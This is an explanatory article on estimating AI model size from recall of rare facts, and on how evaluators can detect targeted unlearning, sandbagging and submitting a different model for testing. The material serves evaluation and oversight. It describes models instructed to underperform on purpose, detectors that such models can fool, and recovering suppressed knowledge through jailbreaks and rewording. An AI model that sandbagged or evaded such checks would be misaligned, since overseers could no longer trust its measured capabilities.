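Nobody can list everything a large model knows, so a test has to use a sample. Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP), a benchmark from 2026, has 1,400 questions that a model can answer only if it has memorised the relevant facts. The benchmark's developer used six reference models of increasing ability to sort the questions into seven tiers of 200, from common knowledge to extreme trivia. A question goes in tier 3, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. He dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a weaker model got them right and a stronger one got them wrong, which usually meant they were ambiguous.

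| Tier | First reference model to answer correctly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | The capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | The founding year of Hunan Normal University |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | The founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion parameters) | The founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine |
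| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | The founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia |
| 7 | None of the six | The country in which Tadekho Hill lies |

The numbers in the Qwen models' names give their sizes in billions of parameters. A model's overall score is the average of its scores on the seven tiers. Wrong answers earn no points, nor does "I don't know", which IKP counts as a refusal. The developer later removed 89 questions that were ambiguous or had an incorrect reference answer, leaving 1,311.

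He then fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open models, whose sizes are public and range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

$$A = \alpha \log_{10} N + \beta$$

$A$ is the score as a fraction and $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The slope $\alpha$ is 0.159, so a model with ten times as many parameters scores 15.9 points higher on average. The intercept $\beta$ is 0.242. The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.910, which means that size, on a logarithmic scale, accounts for 91% of the variation in the open models' scores. Turning the equation round gives an estimate for a closed model:

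$$\hat{N} = 10^{(A-\beta)/\alpha}$$

GPT-5.5, for example, scored 82.6%. Subtracting 0.242 from 0.826 and dividing by 0.159 gives about 3.67. Since $10^{3.67}$ is about 4,700, the estimate is about 4,700 billion parameters, or 4.7 trillion.

The estimate assumes a model that knows these 1,311 facts also knows many others, in roughly the same proportion as the open models do. Targeted unlearning could make that assumption false. The storage limit plays no part in the calculation. Even at a generous 50 bits each, the 1,311 facts would fit in about 33,000 parameters.

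Rare facts have an advantage over ordinary benchmarks for estimating model size, because developers keep finding ways to make small models reason better but don't seem to have found ways to make them store more facts. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, scores for open models of a given size have risen by about two points a month, so the same score implies a much smaller model now than it did two years ago. IKP scores for a given size rose by only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

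To test how well the line predicts size, the developer left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the rest. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the true size. The 90% band, which should contain the true size nine times out of ten, extends by a factor of 3.2 above and below the estimate. For GPT-5.5, the band runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters.

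The $R^2$ makes the method look more precise than it is, because the open models cover four orders of magnitude and even a rough measure can separate tiny models from huge ones. Many of the largest use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the weights are active for each token. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, $R^2$ falls to 0.67, even when all the weights are counted. Very few open models have more than a trillion parameters, so the estimates for the biggest closed models extend the fitted line beyond most of the data.

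### How the first estimates shrank

The first version of the benchmark produced much larger estimates, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. They circulated widely online, and two outside researchers decided to rerun the analysis.

That version deducted a point for every wrong answer. Small models guess a lot, so many of them scored below zero on the harder tiers. According to the paper, these scores stayed negative, but the researchers found that the code raised them to zero. This raised small models' scores far more than large models' and made the fitted line flatter. On a flatter line, each extra point of score corresponds to a larger increase in size, so the estimates for the best models rose sharply.

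The researchers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because several scientists or places shared the name in the question. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They didn't claim this figure was correct. The corrected line fitted the open models less well, with $R^2$ falling from 0.917 to 0.815 and the 90% band widening from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7. They thought the drop in the estimate showed how much such estimates depend on scoring choices. Some findings still held after their checks, including the lack of improvement over time among models of the same size.

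The developer accepted the criticism. He said he had produced the paper, code and questions with AI agents in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them before publication. He recalculated the estimates with different penalties, with and without the floor at zero, and with all the open models or only the mixture-of-experts ones. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He concluded that IKP couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models and that he should have published ranges.

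The revised version, which supplied the slope and the 4.7 trillion figure above, has no penalty for wrong answers. Without one, scores can't go below zero, so the floor no longer matters. This is simpler but not clearly more accurate. With a penalty of one point and the floor at zero, the line fits the open models slightly better, while the estimate for GPT-4.1 falls from 2.2 to 1.2 trillion and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion to 1.2 trillion. The estimates move in opposite directions because GPT-4.1 nearly always guesses on questions it can't answer, while Opus 4.7 often declines. The fit to the open models doesn't show which scoring rule suits these two, and their providers haven't published their sizes.

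Even if nobody tampers with the model, IKP can't reliably distinguish a model with 1 trillion parameters from one with 2 trillion, though it can distinguish one with 5 billion from one with 500 billion.

### The arithmetic of forgetting

If unlearning lowers a model's score by $\Delta$, the ratio of the new estimate to the old one is

$$\frac{\hat{N}_{\text{after}}}{\hat{N}_{\text{before}}} = 10^{-\Delta/\alpha}.$$

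The starting score cancels out, so a given drop in score shrinks every estimate by the same factor. To halve the estimate, $\Delta$ must equal $0.159 \times \log_{10} 2$, or about 4.8 percentage points. That is about 63 of the 1,311 facts if they count as a single pool. The table applies the formula to an imaginary model that scores 80% before unlearning.

| Points lost | Facts lost | Score | Estimated parameters |
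|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80.0% | 3.2 trillion |
| 4.8 | 63 | 75.2% | 1.6 trillion |
| 8.0 | 105 | 72.0% | 1.0 trillion |
| 15.9 | 208 | 64.1% | 320 billion |

A loss of 8 points divides the estimate by 3.2, which takes it to the edge of the method's 90% band. A smaller loss would look like ordinary error. Even if an evaluator knew that the hypothetical model had 3.2 trillion parameters, an estimate of 1.2 trillion wouldn't be a reason to suspect unlearning, because the method can be off by that much for models that haven't unlearned anything.

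The pool is a simplification, because the score is an average of seven tiers. Losing 4.8 points overall is the same as losing about a third of the questions in one tier. If all the losses were in tier 4, the model might do worse there than on the more obscure questions in tier 5, and an evaluator comparing tiers would notice. Losses spread across several tiers would be much harder to notice.

A provider wouldn't have to guess which facts to remove. AIMS's *IKP*, a catalogue entry from a Stanford lab, lists the benchmark under an open licence and notes that results for individual questions have been released. The benchmark's developer had warned that leaked questions could inflate scores, because models might train on the answers. A provider could also use the leaked questions as a forget set to lower its model's score, though fresh questions would expose this.

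Fresh questions would help less if the model had lost a whole category of facts, which could happen for a legitimate reason. In the original set, 345 of the 1,400 questions are about the work of a named computer scientist. Suppose a provider deletes what its model knows about individual researchers to protect their privacy, and suppose the model had matched Claude Fable 5 in every tier and done equally well on each kind of question. Half of the tier 5 questions concern researchers, and Fable 5 scores 91% on that tier, so the model would lose about 45 points there. Averaged over all seven tiers, the loss would be about 16 points. The estimated size would drop roughly tenfold, although the model had as many parameters as before and the provider hadn't tried to mislead anyone.

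All of this is arithmetic. IKP's developer didn't test deliberate unlearning, and there appears to be no published experiment that estimates a model's size from rare facts before and after unlearning. The calculation assumes that a provider can remove the chosen facts and leave the others intact. Experiments with RMU on hazardous knowledge give some reason to think a provider could come close, but RMU also damaged knowledge of neighbouring subjects, and obscure founding years may behave differently from virology. Researchers could test this on an open model, whose true size they would know.

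### Refusals as a natural experiment

Refusals offer indirect evidence that forgetting would lower a size estimate, because declining to answer lowers the score just as forgetting would. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on IKP, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. Taken literally, these scores mean that the newer model is about 22 times smaller, with 49 billion parameters instead of 1.1 trillion.

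The difference in refusal rates suggests another explanation. On tier 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions and Sonnet 4 refused 85%. The older model scored 77% on that tier, so it wasn't just guessing more freely. IKP's developer assumes that Sonnet 4 knows at least as much as its predecessor, so he attributes most of the gap to a more cautious refusal policy. He acknowledges that the older model's answers make this plausible but don't prove it. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size of either model, and Sonnet 4 could be smaller or could have learned fewer of these facts in the first place.

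Open models give firmer evidence because their sizes are public.

| Model | Actual parameters | IKP score | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning on | 1.6 trillion | 77.3% | 2.2 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 1.6 trillion | 60.1% | 181 billion |
| Hermes 3 405B | 405 billion | 45.6% | 22 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 284 billion | 74.8% | 1.5 trillion |

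The first two rows describe the same weights. When DeepSeek V4 Pro reasons in writing before answering, its estimated size is about right, but with reasoning off the estimate is a twelfth of that. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact, but it can't put new facts in the weights, so the model must have had much of the knowledge it didn't show with reasoning off. Refusals account for a lot of the difference. Without reasoning, the model scored 34% on tier 5 and gave wrong answers to only 2% of the questions, so it must have declined most of the rest.

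Reasoning can lower a model's score as well as raise it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell by 11 points with reasoning, apparently because the model became more cautious, and that drop alone would shrink its estimated size almost fivefold. Hermes 3 also seems to have been cautious. It gave almost no wrong answers on the harder tiers, and its estimated size is about an eighteenth of its real size.

Some of the recorded refusals may be failed connections. The outside researchers found that the benchmark's code could treat a failed connection as an empty answer, which the grading model then classed as a refusal. This happened to them when their credit with the service ran out halfway through a test. An evaluator who gets a surprisingly low estimate should read the answers before drawing conclusions about the model.

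Refusals are an imperfect comparison for unlearning, because an evaluator can see and count them. After unlearning, a model might say "I don't know", like a cautious model, or give a wrong answer, like an ignorant one. IKP gives all of these responses a score of zero. The refusals still show that further training, or even a change of settings, can shift the estimate by more than a factor of ten without changing the number of parameters, so an evaluator can't treat a shift that large as proof of unlearning.

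### Why a low estimate doesn't prove that a model is small

If a model recalls many unrelated rare facts from memory, it must have enough parameters to store them. If it fails to recall them, it may be small, but it may also have seen them too rarely in training, be declining to answer, or have forgotten them, and none of these reduces the number of parameters. The estimate is therefore at best a lower bound, and unlearning can push it further below the true size.

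The IKP estimate isn't completely safe even as a lower bound, because it can be too high. The inequality between bits and parameters is strict, but IKP extrapolates from a sample instead of counting all the bits a model holds, so a model that knows more than is usual for its size will get too high an estimate. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and an estimate of 1.5 trillion. Even the bottom of the 90% band, which is the estimate divided by 3.2, is about 480 billion. A model could also score too high because it had trained on the published questions or was using a search engine without the evaluators' knowledge.

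A high estimate is still more informative than a low one. Suppose a provider declares that its model has 300 billion parameters. If IKP gives 3 trillion, the evaluator has a reason to ask for an explanation, although the provider may have a good one. If IKP gives 300 billion, the declaration could be accurate, or the model could have 3 trillion parameters and have lost 16 points to refusals or unlearning. The evaluator can't tell which is true from the score alone, but someone with access to the weights could count the parameters.

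## Checks that need only the model's answers

Most outside evaluators can't count a model's parameters, but they can read its answers. They should count refusals, nonsense and wrong answers separately before calculating anything, because only wrong answers look like ignorance. A refusal usually reflects a safety policy, and nonsense suggests damage or a technical fault.

### Public questions and fresh ones

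A cheap check for deleted test items is to compare the public questions with new ones of similar difficulty. Suppose a model gets 70.0% of IKP's 1,311 public questions right, and 74.8% of 1,311 fresh ones. The gap is 4.8 points, enough to halve the estimate of the model's size. To see whether chance could explain it, the evaluator divides the gap by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{p_{\text{fresh}} - p_{\text{public}}}{\sqrt{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{fresh}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{public}}}\right)}} = \frac{0.048}{0.01746} \approx 2.75$$

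Here $\bar{p}$ is the combined score on both sets, 72.4%. If the sets were equally hard for the model, a gap this large in this direction would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000. With 200 questions in each set, the same gap would give a $z$ of 1.07 and would occur by chance about one time in seven.

It is unusual for a model to do worse on public questions than on fresh ones. Public questions tend to leak into training data along with their answers, so a model would normally do better on them.

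The calculation ignores the possibility that the new questions are easier. If they were five points easier, a model that had unlearned nothing would produce much the same result. The evaluator can check this by giving both sets to several other models. If those models do about equally well on the two sets, a difference in difficulty probably isn't the cause. Drawing the new questions from the same sources as the old ones also helps. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) took 557 of its questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and its questions about researchers from publication records. Both sources contain plenty of unused facts.

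A gap that remains after these checks suggests that something happened to the published items in particular. The cause could still be innocent. Some developers try to prevent cheating by filtering their training data to remove documents that overlap with public benchmarks, which might remove the only page that gives a museum's founding year.

### A profile across fields

Fresh questions don't help if a provider has removed the model's knowledge of a whole field, as RMU's effect on WMDP's withheld questions showed. The evaluator then needs to compare the model's scores across many fields and with those of earlier versions.

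Suppose a provider's previous model scored 72% in virology, 70% in genetics and 68% in organic chemistry, and the new one scores 31%, 74% and 73%. A weaker model would normally score lower in all three subjects. A drop only in virology suggests that the provider changed something on purpose, though it may have had a good reason.

The profile has to include subjects close to the suspected gap, because broad tests can miss the damage. For *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) had GPT-5.2 write safe, expert-level questions on topics close to WMDP's hazardous ones, 100 in biology and 100 in cybersecurity. RMU barely changed Zephyr-7B's MMLU score but cut its score on these questions from 98% to 47% in biology and from 96% to 46% in cybersecurity. A human expert validated the cybersecurity questions, but not the biology ones. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes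 in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) also found that unlearning can destroy harmless knowledge without lowering standard benchmark scores much.

Evaluators can't tell from a gap in the profile alone how it arose. The provider may have unlearned the subject, trained the model to refuse questions about it, or left it out of the original training data. Earlier versions of the model can help evaluators tell these causes apart. If the provider says the old and new models came from the same base model, missing training data can't explain why only the new one fails.

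### Changing the question

The evaluator can next try to recover the missing knowledge by asking for it in other ways. Unlearning often suppresses an answer only for questions that resemble the training examples. Yoon and colleagues note that paraphrases, translations and jailbreaks often suffice to bring back supposedly forgotten content.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested this on Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B after unlearning with RMU or with LLMU, an older method based on gradient ascent. They translated the questions, replaced technical terms with everyday words, rewrote questions as poems, and put five solved questions from another subject before each question. The table gives their results on WMDP biology as percentages. The figures in brackets count only the questions the model answered.

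| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | With the best change | Best change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 (59.4) | 37.4 (48.6) | Hindi translation |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 (29.6) | 21.3 (30.4) | Five elementary maths examples |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 (68.9) | 25.4 (33.3) | Bengali translation |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 (39.1) | 29.3 (32.1) | Hindi translation |

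The first row shows a twelvefold increase from 3%, but that first score was low mainly because the model rarely answered. The figures imply that it answered only about 5% of the questions and got most of those right. In Hindi it answered about 77% and got nearly half of those right, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so it still had much of the knowledge.

In the second row, the score doubled mainly because the examples led Llama to answer more often. Its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at about 30%, and most of the extra correct answers could have been guesses. An evaluator who compared only the total scores would see a recovery in both rows and wrongly treat them as the same kind of result.

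Trying many prompts and reporting the best result can also make a model seem to recover knowledge when it is only guessing. On a test of 200 four-option questions, a model that guesses every answer scores 25% on average. If it guesses afresh under 20 different prompts, its best score will average about 31%. The evaluator should choose the most effective prompt using half of the questions and measure recovery with that prompt on the other half.

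### Newer recovery tests

Diamant and colleagues tried harder to elicit correct answers from Llama 3 8B after each of five unlearning methods. They put related passages or solved questions before each test question, sometimes using solved questions from the test itself. They also tried three jailbreaks, one of which requires access to the weights, so an outside evaluator couldn't reproduce the whole procedure. Before unlearning, the model scored 69.1% in biology.

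| Unlearning method | Score on plain questions | Best recovered score |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% |
| simNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% |

On plain questions, RMU and simNPO look almost the same. NPO and simNPO train the model against the unwanted answers, and simNPO seems to have left most of the knowledge recoverable. RMU's small increase could partly come from picking the best of many attempts. RMU also cut this model's MMLU score from 60% to 40%, which any evaluator would notice. But on Zephyr, RMU did little general damage and the recovery was still small, from 31.7% to 36.4%.

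In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) recovered much more from models treated with RMU, NPO, simNPO or AltPO. They taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model facts about 200 invented authors, then used each method to try to make it forget two of them. A second model wrote prompts to extract the targeted facts, using tactics such as role-play, false authority and unfinished sentences, and revised the prompts that failed. Depending on the method, between 72.8% and 84.3% of the responses leaked information, compared with 87.5% before unlearning.

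These rates depend on a generous standard. A third model scored each response for leakage, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. When Gupta and colleagues checked ten responses by hand, they agreed with the automated verdict on seven. An evaluator using this method should run the same attack on a model that never saw the facts, because the scoring model might also count plausible guesses as leaks.

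Translation on its own recovered almost nothing in this experiment. Questions in seven languages, including Hindi, produced a leakage rate of 2.95%, although Hindi was one of the most effective changes in Doshi and Stickland's experiment. The two experiments used different models and facts, so it isn't clear why the results differed. An evaluator shouldn't conclude much when one kind of rewording fails.

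Changing the format can also expose knowledge that multiple-choice tests miss. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares 12 methods and finds that models with the same multiple-choice result can differ widely when they have to write an answer. An evaluator could also ask indirect questions, such as whether the bridge in the obscure town was already open when the *Titanic* sank in 1912, instead of asking when it opened. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Unlearning Mirage* that questions requiring several steps, or using another name for the same thing, can recover supposedly forgotten facts.

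If the evaluator clearly recovers the knowledge with prompts that didn't contain the answers, this shows that the knowledge was suppressed, though not that the provider meant to deceive anyone. If the evaluator can't recover it, the knowledge may be gone, or the evaluator may not have found the right prompt.

### Consistency across contexts

Inconsistent answers might also reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose. James Sullivan's *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes biosecurity questions written in two versions, one like an exam and the other like a casual request. Frontier models instructed to sandbag could recognize what looked like a test, and their accuracy differed by more than 50% between the versions. An unlearned model has lost access to the topic, so it would probably do badly on both.

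Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues (*Same Question, Different Lies*, 2026) developed a more general test called Cross-Context Consistency, or C³. They argue that a model without a capability will fail in much the same way however the evaluator phrases a question, while a model hiding the capability has to fail on purpose each time and may do so inconsistently.

In its simple form, C³ converts the answers to the different versions of a question into embeddings, vectors that represent their meaning, and averages the distances between them. If every pair of $k$ answers counts equally, the inconsistency is

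$$I = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\frac{\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{e}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_j\rVert}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$. Answers with the same meaning have a distance near zero. The test needs no training data and no access to the model's internals. Lin and colleagues report that it still gave a useful signal on models prompted or fine-tuned to sandbag when other answer-based methods failed.

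The signal is far from decisive. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin and colleagues report that cross-context consistency caught 67% of sandbagging with a false-positive rate of 5%. If those rates applied to whole models and one model in 20 was sandbagging, only about 41% of flagged models would be sandbaggers. The paper also shows that a detector can easily look better than it is. A lie detector based on embeddings caught 89% of cases in tests that mixed different models, but 2% when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise the models instead of the deception.

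There is also evidence against the assumption that a model answers consistently when it doesn't know the answer. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) introduces a separate measure, also called C3, of how much a model's answers change when an irrelevant sentence is put before the question. It compares 30 samples with such sentences to 30 without. Across 16 models, answers were less stable on questions the models knew poorly. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, a randomly chosen correct answer was more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one about 82% of the time.

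Both findings could be right if pretending makes a model less consistent than ignorance does, or if the two measures respond to different kinds of change. The safest comparison for an evaluator is with honest models that score equally low on the same questions. Even then, the result may reveal little about unlearning. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports that unlearned models often invent answers or contradict themselves, so inconsistency doesn't prove that a model is choosing to fail. In a blind trial by the UK's AI Security Institute, answer-based methods of detecting sandbagging mostly failed.

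### Scores below chance

To check whether a patient is faking memory loss, psychologists can show the patient a series of pictures and later ask which of two pictures was in the series. A patient who remembers nothing should be right about half the time. A patient who is right far less often must recognise many of the pictures and be deliberately choosing the wrong ones.

The same logic applies to multiple-choice tests for AI. On 200 questions with four options each, guessing gives an average of 50 correct answers. If a model gets only 35 right, the one-sided probability of a result that low or lower is

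$$P(X \leq 35) = \sum_{k=0}^{35}\binom{200}{k}\,0.25^k\,0.75^{200-k} \approx 0.007.$$

That is good evidence against guessing, but the evaluator has to rule out some simpler explanations. The evaluator must exclude unanswered questions, because they alone can push a score below chance, as they did for Llama 3 8B after LLMU. A model that knows nothing can also score below chance by always choosing the same option. If A is the correct answer to only 35 of the 200 questions, a model that always chooses A will get only 35 right. Shuffling the options solves this problem. Some questions also have tempting wrong answers that mislead a partly informed model, so the evaluator should check how weaker honest models do on them.

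This test detects deliberate wrong answers but not forgetting. If the knowledge is gone, the model will guess and score about 25%, and it will probably score about the same if unlearning has scrambled its processing of the topic. One exception is training that rewards particular wrong answers, as AltPO does. A provider that used such a method on a test's own questions could push the score below chance even if the model no longer knew the right answers, though whoever chose the wrong answers would have needed to know the right ones.

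Deliberate underperformance doesn't always produce below-chance scores. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three small models to underperform on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each question had ten options, so guessing would give 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

Two of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3.5 mini, mostly ignored the instruction. Llama 3 8B followed it, but did so by choosing E for 31.8% of the questions and F for 26.1% rather than by avoiding the correct answers. Qwen and Phi could avoid correct answers. When Cacioli told them to pick the option least likely to be right, Qwen's score in economics fell to 2.4% and Phi's to 3.0%.

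Cacioli then checked whether Llama's preference for E came from the way the test arranged its options. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), he rotated the options so that every answer moved to a different letter. Llama chose E for 51.2% of the questions before the rotation and 49.9% after. With the options rotated, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

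An evaluator can measure this kind of clustering with entropy. If $p_j$ is the share of answers at position $j$, the normalised entropy for ten options is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} p_j\log p_j.$$

The normalized entropy of a model's answer letters is 1 if the model uses every letter equally often and 0 if it always uses the same one. Llama's entropy was 0.972 when it answered honestly and 0.681 when it was instructed to underperform.

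That is a large drop, but only one small model showed it, and the false-positive rate is unknown. The pattern was also less clear for individual questions. Cacioli had decided in advance to count the behaviour as position-tracking only if Llama kept the same letter for more than half the questions after the rotation, and it did so for 37.3%. A more capable model could spread its wrong answers evenly. Clustering also isn't proof of sandbagging, because an unlearned model might favour one letter when it doesn't know the answer.

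### Is the tested model the one that customers get?

All of these checks can give a reassuring result if the provider submits one model for evaluation and serves customers another. The most direct precaution is to repeat the low-scoring evaluation after launch, through an ordinary customer account that the provider can't link to the evaluator. A much higher score would need explaining, even if every earlier check had found nothing.

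Model equality testing looks for smaller differences. The evaluator saves several answers to each of a set of prompts during the evaluation, then collects the same number from the public service with the same settings. One way to compare the two collections is maximum mean discrepancy, which Wu and colleagues use for their consistency measure:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

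Here $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the tested model, $z$ and $z'$ are answers from the served model, and $k$ measures how similar two answers are. If the models are the same, answers should be as similar between the two sets as within each set, so the result should be close to zero.

The distance between the two sets of answers won't be exactly zero even if the model hasn't changed, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary, so the evaluator needs a threshold. A standard way to set one is to pool the two sets of answers to each prompt, split them at random, and recalculate the distance. After repeating this 1,000 times, the evaluator can see whether the real distance is larger than 95% of the random ones, which is the usual 5% significance level. For a weekly check, 1% would be more sensible, since at 5% an unchanged model would trigger two or three false alarms a year.

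Li describes how Gao and colleagues (2025) used model equality testing to check 31 endpoints, the access points through which companies offer a model, for Meta's open Llama models. With about 10 samples per prompt, they found that 11 of the endpoints gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's own weights. A company can cause such a difference without cheating, for example by compressing the weights to save money or adding instructions that change the answers. Tests of this kind can also miss real changes. In another study Li cites, tests based on output text failed to detect compression about half the time.

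Good unlearning leaves most of a model's behaviour alone, so a test that uses only general prompts might not distinguish an unlearned model from the original. The evaluator should also include questions on the subject on which the model scored low. These will reveal some legitimate differences too, such as Claude Fable 5 openly passing flagged cybersecurity requests to another model.

### Shared wrong answers

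If the two models differ, their mistakes can help show whether one came from the other. Li proposes measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions about rare facts. Two versions of the same model are more likely to do this than two unrelated models, because they share most of what they learned. Unrelated models that don't know when a museum opened, for example, will often guess different years.

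Suppose two models both give wrong founding years for the same 200 museums. If each picked independently from 50 equally plausible years, they would agree on about four. Agreement on 90 would be very hard to explain unless the models had a common origin or had learned from the same errors. Real guesses aren't spread so evenly, since unrelated models may both favour a round number or confuse the same two museums. To set a threshold, the evaluator should measure how often pairs of open models with publicly known origins agree, using some pairs built from the same base model and others trained separately.

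Li combines this measure with the overlap in what the models know, defined as the number of rare facts both know divided by the number at least one knows. He reports that the combination can distinguish models that share weights, models given different later training, and models retrained from scratch. It should help detect unlearning because a provider that removes virology knowledge has no reason to change the model's wrong guesses about museums. If the tested and served models share those guesses but only the served model knows virology, the tested model may be an edited version of the served one.

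A shared origin doesn't prove that two models are the same size. A small model trained on a larger model's answers may copy its mistakes, so shared errors can't by themselves disprove a provider's claim that its model is small. The method also needs enough wrong answers to compare. A cautious model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning off would give only about four wrong answers to the 200 questions in IKP's tier 5.

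## Fine-tuning the model to see whether the knowledge returns

If rewording the questions doesn't bring back missing knowledge, training the model might. In a relearning test, the evaluator fine-tunes the model on some of the missing facts and then asks about the others, as in the example of the obscure town and its bridge.

### Testing facts outside the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning on some facts can restore others because unlearning tends to affect a whole subject at once. If a model has acquired a general tendency to answer virology questions wrongly, for example, training it to answer a few hundred correctly would weaken that tendency for the rest.

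The facts have to be independent of one another. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help a model infer that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980. But a model that learns which enzyme a drug blocks might work out which disease the drug treats, and the evaluator could mistake this reasoning for memory.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after the original training, and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer if

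$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact, the weights give no clue whether the right year is 1948 or 1949.

It isn't practical to calculate how much of the knowledge remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They split the unlearned facts at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$, fine-tune the model on $T$, and test it on $V$. A high score on $V$ means the weights still held the answers. A score close to chance suggests they held little of that knowledge.

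### How much knowledge came back

Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 8B for most of their experiments and tested it on four sets of facts.

| Facts | How the model learned them | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Years of major 20th-century events | Original training | At least 88% |
| MMLU questions, grouped into largely unrelated subjects | Original training | At least 88% |
| WMDP questions, without near-duplicates or tests of skill | Original training | At least 88% |
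| Birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning by the researchers | High for RMU, below 35% for the other two methods |

Each set had five parts of 157 questions. The researchers fine-tuned the model on four parts, or 628 questions, and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with a different part held out. Filtering the questions to keep the facts independent left only 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity.

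The study compared three unlearning methods: RMU; gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set; and training the model on wrong answers to the questions. The forget set contained plain sentences, while the fine-tuning and the tests used multiple-choice questions, so the unlearning had to affect more than one format to lower the score. The main results cover only models that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retain set.

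The recovery rate compares the unlearned model with the original after both have had the same fine-tuning:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after fine-tuning}}$$

The rate was at least 88% for everything the model had learned in its original training, whichever method the researchers used. This figure is slightly high because they chose the learning rate and stopping point that scored best on the held-out questions. Each score also has a margin of error of up to 5.5 points.

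Stronger unlearning did little to stop fine-tuning from restoring the knowledge. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and fine-tuning still brought back most of the historical dates. They also tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B released with WMDP and recovered most of its lost accuracy. The WMDP paper had raised the suspicion that RMU might obscure knowledge more than remove it, and this result supports that suspicion.

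### Facts that seemed to disappear

In the first results, fine-tuning brought back the invented birthdays too. Then a reviewer asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that some people appeared more than once with different birth years. After they fixed the mistake, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods.

A rate of 35% is little evidence of partial recovery, because a model can score that much with almost no knowledge. Each question had four options, so guessing gives 25%. As a control, the researchers gave the same fine-tuning to a model that had never learned the birthdays, and it scored 31.2% at best. If the original model knew nearly all of them, a recovery rate just under 35% means a score just under 35%, barely better than the control's.

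The test might also have missed birthdays that were still in the weights. To check, Deeb and Roger deliberately hid birthdays in a model. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%, and then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Its score fell to 35% on those birthdays but was still 82% on the others. Fine-tuning quickly raised the 35% to 83%. The test can therefore find birthdays that are hidden, at least in this way, which makes it more likely that the other two methods had removed the birthdays rather than hidden them.

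Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are shallow and easy to erase. If so, the many experiments that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them would make unlearning look more thorough than it is. But their evidence comes from only one dataset, and Gupta and colleagues got models to leak invented facts after unlearning just by prompting them. A provider's model will have learned most of its dangerous knowledge in its original training, so the 88% figure is more relevant to an evaluator.

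### Recovery from other material

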